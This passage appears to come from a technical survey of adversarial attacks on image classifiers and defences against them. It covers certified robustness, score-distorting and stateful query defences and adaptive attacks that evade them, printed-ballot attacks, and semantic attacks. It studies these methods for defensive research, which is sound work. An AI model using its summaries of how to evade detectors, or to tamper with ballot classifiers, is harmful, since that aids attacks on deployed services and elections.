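All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, while randomised smoothing gives a lower bound that holds against any attack. It turns any classifier into one that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A small perturbation can't change the vote much, because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ are largely the same images. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter calculated the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no perturbation can change the result if its ℓ2 length is less than

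R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies come back as "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the share of "cat" votes from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

The true share p is unknown, so the defender makes a cautiously low estimate of it from a sample, often of 100,000 noisy copies. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong and takes far more computation than an ordinary prediction. More noise increases R for a given p, but it makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

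Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. On CIFAR-10, their method certified about 65% at the same budget. The highest robust accuracy measured by attacks at this budget is 84.97% in the list by Croce and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues report 86.06%.

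### Certificates for ℓ∞ and ℓ0

An ℓ2 certificate also covers small ℓ∞ perturbations. If all d values in an image change by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The radius of 0.64 in the example therefore certifies an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1.

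ℓ∞ certificates therefore usually rely on the structure of the network. One approach is to use interval bounds, as for text, and to train the network to keep them narrow. The network on RobustBench with a certified accuracy of 32.24%, only 0.4 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, uses bounds of this kind. But it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly.

Another approach uses ℓ∞-distance networks, in which each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored pattern. If no input value changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε, however many layers the network has. The predicted label therefore can't change if the highest class score leads by more than 2ε, or about 0.063 for a budget of 8/255. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified 40.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, far below the 73.71% and 74.97% that the best adversarially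 trained networks keep under attack. Stronger attacks may lower those two figures, but a developer who needs a guarantee today has to accept much lower accuracy.

Against ℓ0 attacks, randomised ablation hides most of the pixels at random and takes a vote across many such copies of the image, as RanMASK does with words. If each copy of a 784-pixel MNIST digit shows only 45 pixels and an attacker changes 8, about 62% of the copies show none of the changed pixels. The attacker can therefore influence at most about 38% of the votes, so the correct label keeps its majority if it originally had more than 88% of the votes.

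Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced this method in 2020 and certified more than half of MNIST digits against any change to 8 pixels. In the σ-zero tests, the attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an adversarially trained MNIST network. So on these simple images, the guarantee for one network is close to the measured robustness of another.

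## Defences against query attacks, and evidence from deployed systems

Robust training and certified defences change the classifier itself and usually lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A developer who runs a classifier as an online service can instead leave its weaknesses in place and make them harder to find. Query attacks compare the service's replies, so the service can make its replies less precise, distort them or refuse to answer. These measures do not stop an attacker who has the model's weights, or one who sends a single image prepared on a surrogate model.

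### Random noise

Random Noise Defense (RND) adds noise to every image before classifying it. Suppose a new square in Square Attack cuts the true class's lead from 0.40 to 0.37, and the noise shifts each reading of the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker sees a fall only about 66% of the time. Averaging 25 readings of each image raises this to 98%. Javeri and colleagues point out that other random defences are also vulnerable to averaging.

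Fu and colleagues tested RND on 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet had classified correctly. They allowed Square Attack 2,500 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Under attack, the network's accuracy was 1.6% without a defence and 53.3% with the stronger of two noise settings. But that noise also made the network misclassify 4.2% of the images when there was no attack. None of the attacks in this test averaged the outputs of repeated queries, so 53.3% is probably too optimistic.

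### Misleading scores

A service can also alter the scores after classification without changing any predicted label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, divides the possible leads of the true class, measured as differences between logits, into intervals and reverses the order within each one. With intervals of length 6, AAA reports an actual lead of 5 as 1 and an actual lead of 4 as 2. An attacker who reduces the lead from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change.

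An attacker can respond by looking for increases in the reported lead instead of decreases. A second version of AAA uses a wavy curve, which misleads the attacker in some places and not in others. Fu and colleagues beat both versions by lowering the reported lead until progress stops, then raising it until progress stops, and continuing to alternate. They argue that any smooth curve has this weakness, because it always has stretches where one of the two directions is reliable.

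Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) therefore uses a broken curve. It cuts each interval into 50 narrow bands. As the true lead falls, the reported lead falls in one band and rises in the next, alternating across the interval. With their settings, true leads of 5.00, 4.90 and 4.78 are reported as 0.30, 5.23 and 0.37. An attacker who accepts the 0.30 gets stuck, because every smaller true lead in the same interval is reported as larger than 0.30.

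Fu and colleagues proved that an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements is very unlikely to defeat a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the lead starts at 6 or more. If, for example, no step can change the true lead by more than 0.5, the attack succeeds at most once in 2,048 attempts. In the experiments, the ordinary Square Attack still fooled the network on 28% of images, so these assumptions evidently don't always hold.

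The table shows the WideResNet's accuracy under four versions of Square Attack. Random exploration sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, and simulated annealing does so less often as the attack goes on.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | RND, stronger noise | AAA, reversed | AAA, wavy | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
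| Random exploration | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, compared with 53.1% for RND and 22.2% and 36.8% for the two versions of AAA. But the tactic that did best against DLD is a weak attack in general. It left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so DLD added less than three points against it. A tactic that escapes DLD's traps without weakening Square Attack so much might lower DLD's accuracy much further.

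An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD neither helps nor hinders such label-only attacks. One of them, RayS, averaged 574 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 at this perturbation budget, well within the 2,500 allowed here. Altering scores therefore forces an attacker to make several times as many queries at most, unless the service also resists label-only attacks.

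The same limit applies to the Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues proposed in October 2026. It computes how the network's logits respond to changes in the image, then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate points away from the true one. The adjustment keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. Because the method involves no randomness, averaging doesn't help the attacker.

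### Remembering earlier queries

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each user's queries and looking for this pattern. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers and is trained to place shifted or rotated copies of an image close together. If the average distance from a new query to the 50 nearest stored queries is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

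On CIFAR-10, a label-only version of NES triggered 6,377 detections per adversarial example and Boundary Attack triggered 288, so an attacker would have needed about one account per detection. Chen and colleagues also tested their detector against query blinding, which changes the brightness, angle or position of each image before sending it. Every version of NES with query blinding still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

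Faster attacks later made this much less of an obstacle. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) evaded the same detector with an average of two accounts for Square Attack and three for SurFree, a label-only attack that searches random directions. Both attacks were untargeted, while those in the 2019 test had to produce a chosen label, so the easier goal explains part of the difference.

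Blacklight, from 2022, keeps one store of past queries for all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into overlapping segments and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each one. A small change to the image leaves many rounded segments unchanged, so their hashes match. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query when about half of them match those of a stored image. PIHA, a similar defence, uses hashes based on colour and texture.

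Feng and colleagues noticed that an attacker can learn from every rejection. Their adaptive strategy first uses rejections to find out how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. It then makes the attack's probes and steps just large enough, and replaces any query that the service still rejects. The table shows success rates before and after this change, on 100 images per test.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | ImageNet, Blacklight | ImageNet, PIHA |
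|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | 0% → 99% | 0% → 100% | 14% → 92% |
| Square Attack | 0% → 93% | 0% → 84% | 28% → 87% |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0% → 82% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 91% |
| SurFree | 0% → 81% | 0% → 93% | 0% → 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% → 98% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 46% |

Against adapted attacks, the defence mostly just raises the attacker's costs, and not by much. NES needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 900. At commercial rates, the largest extra cost was about $18 per image, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. A stricter threshold helped little. It raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adapted attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

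The strategy also worked on text, though less well. Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%, and an adapted attack brought it back to 78%. That attack changed 20% of the words on average, so some of the texts probably lost their original meaning.

Liu and colleagues later made a randomised version of DPAttack that avoids producing matching hashes, while Blacklight caught rival label-only attacks 95% to 100% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

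Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to improve that trade-off with a second test. Unlike a security camera, which also sends many similar images, an attacker chooses each query based on the classifier's last reply, and this leaves a pattern in the sequence of scores. Their detector first uses secret random choices to look for similar queries, then checks the scores for this pattern. It caught every attack sequence with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector.

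They report that it also withstands the strategy by Feng and colleagues. But that strategy makes the queries less alike without hiding the pattern in the scores. A false alarm rate of 6% is also high for a busy service. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every attack.

### Compression, detection and visibility together

Many services compress uploaded images, which can erase a faint perturbation even when compression isn't intended as a defence. Panebianco and colleagues tested this in June 2025 using score-based attacks meant to get pictures of cats classified as "dog". They also tested their own attack, ECLIPSE, which estimates gradients at some of the pixels and blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. It uses a surrogate network to identify which parts of the picture matter most.

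The table shows three tests. An example counted as surviving JPEG compression if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The detector looked for unusual frequency patterns. Its score is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1.0 if it separates altered from original images perfectly. In the last column, 127 people rated how visible the changes were.

| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's score | Rated unaltered or only slightly visible |
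|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

No attack did best on all three tests. Square Attack's large blocks partly survive compression, but both software and people can spot them easily. SimBA-DCT's smooth waves are the hardest to see, but compression removes them most easily. ECLIPSE is the best compromise, although it needed a median of 8,125 queries.

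The 89% success rate after compression that the paper's conclusion reports for ECLIPSE is actually the share of examples that lost less than 0.3 in confidence. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even the median loss of 0.15 will often bring an example back below 0.5.

Panebianco and colleagues compressed the images after the attack had finished. If a service compresses every upload before classifying it, the results of the attacker's queries already include the effect of compression, so the attacker can favour changes that survive it. The survival rates of 1% to 19% therefore apply to attackers who didn't prepare for compression.

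### Printed ballots

Printing and scanning distort an image more than compression does, and the attacker can't correct the result afterwards. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's empty bubbles so that the classifier counts them as votes. The researchers assume white-box access because US voting standards don't allow manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. None of the classifiers they attacked is in use in US elections.

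Kamal and colleagues tested APGD under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, along with three versions of PGD-ℓ0. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples across all budgets and four models. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and, for each attack, chose the largest budget they considered imperceptible. The table shows accuracy at those budgets before and after printing.

| Model | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 20 |
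|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 50.0% → 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% → 100% | 0.0% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% → 100% | 0.0% → 98.9% | 0.0% → 97.1% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 49.9% → 50.1% |

Half of the test images were empty bubbles and half were filled. Models often misclassified all the empty bubbles but classified the filled ones correctly, so 50% accuracy can mean this attacker succeeded completely. The ℓ0 attacks had little effect after printing. For two of them, the experts' choice allowed only one pixel to change.

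Kamal and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks work best on digital images while ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks work best on paper, and that anyone assessing a voting system has to print the adversarial examples. The need for printing is the stronger conclusion, because ResNet-20 misclassified every attacked image in digital form but classified nearly all of them correctly once they were printed, which no digital test would have predicted.

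The change in ranking depends mostly on VGG-16, where only the ℓ1 attack remained effective. On CaiT, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 results differ by 0.2 points. On ResNet-20, all three attacks essentially failed, since the network classified 97.6% of unattacked printed images correctly. The tests also used only one printer model and one scanner.

They also derived a formula for how many ballots the attacker has to alter, assuming that the noise always works and that officials discard a ballot with two marks for the same race. If a million people vote and the real result would be 50% to 49%, with 1% leaving the race blank, altering about 2.3% of the ballots gives the attacker's candidate a 95% chance of winning. People counting by hand would see the altered bubbles as empty, so a manual audit could expose the attack.

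### Attacks with no limit on size

Some attacks have no norm bound. They recolour objects or redraw parts of a picture with an image-generating model, on the assumption that people won't notice a change that looks natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCOOTER* by asking 346 people to rate real and altered ImageNet pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The first three in the table change colours, and the other three use diffusion models.

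| Attack | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have called an attack imperceptible if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest difference was 1.1. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the most obvious to people, and the least obvious one hardly ever worked. A less robust target might have needed smaller changes. The participants also knew that some of the pictures had been altered, so people who aren't looking for changes would probably notice fewer of them.

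Software was a poor substitute for the human judges. Natural Color Fool scored best on several standard measures of image quality. GPT-4o identified 95% of that attack's images as altered, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

### What real attackers do

Whether visible changes matter depends on who sees the input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tricks. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that a commercial image-based detector had missed. The attackers had used tricks such as blurring, cropping or covering a company's logo, which require neither gradients nor thousands of queries.

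Two well-known evasions of commercial products from 2019 only partly support this. Researchers at Skylight Cyber got most of their malware samples past Cylance's antivirus program by adding text from a popular computer game, which the classifier treated as a sign that a file was harmless. This is essentially the same as adding innocent words to spam, although the researchers found the right text by reverse-engineering the product.

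The other case was closer to the attacks in the research literature. Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They collected the scores, trained a surrogate on them and used it to find words that made an email look safer. The attackers in both cases were security researchers, so the cases show what is possible but give little evidence of what criminals usually do.

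Criminals can probably afford query attacks. Feng and colleagues put the extra cost of evading a stateful defence at a few dollars, and they note that researchers have already used query attacks on real systems. Criminals more likely hold back because cropping a logo is easier and often works. If detectors get better at catching such tricks, attackers will have more reason to try optimised ones.

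Some attacks may also be missing from the public record, since a faint perturbation is much harder to notice than a blurred logo. Query attacks should be easier to find because they leave hundreds or thousands of near-duplicates in a service's logs, but only if the operator keeps and checks those logs. The argument also dates from a time when computing gradients took some expertise. AI agents can now write and run attacks on published defences, which could let people who have never computed a gradient use these methods.
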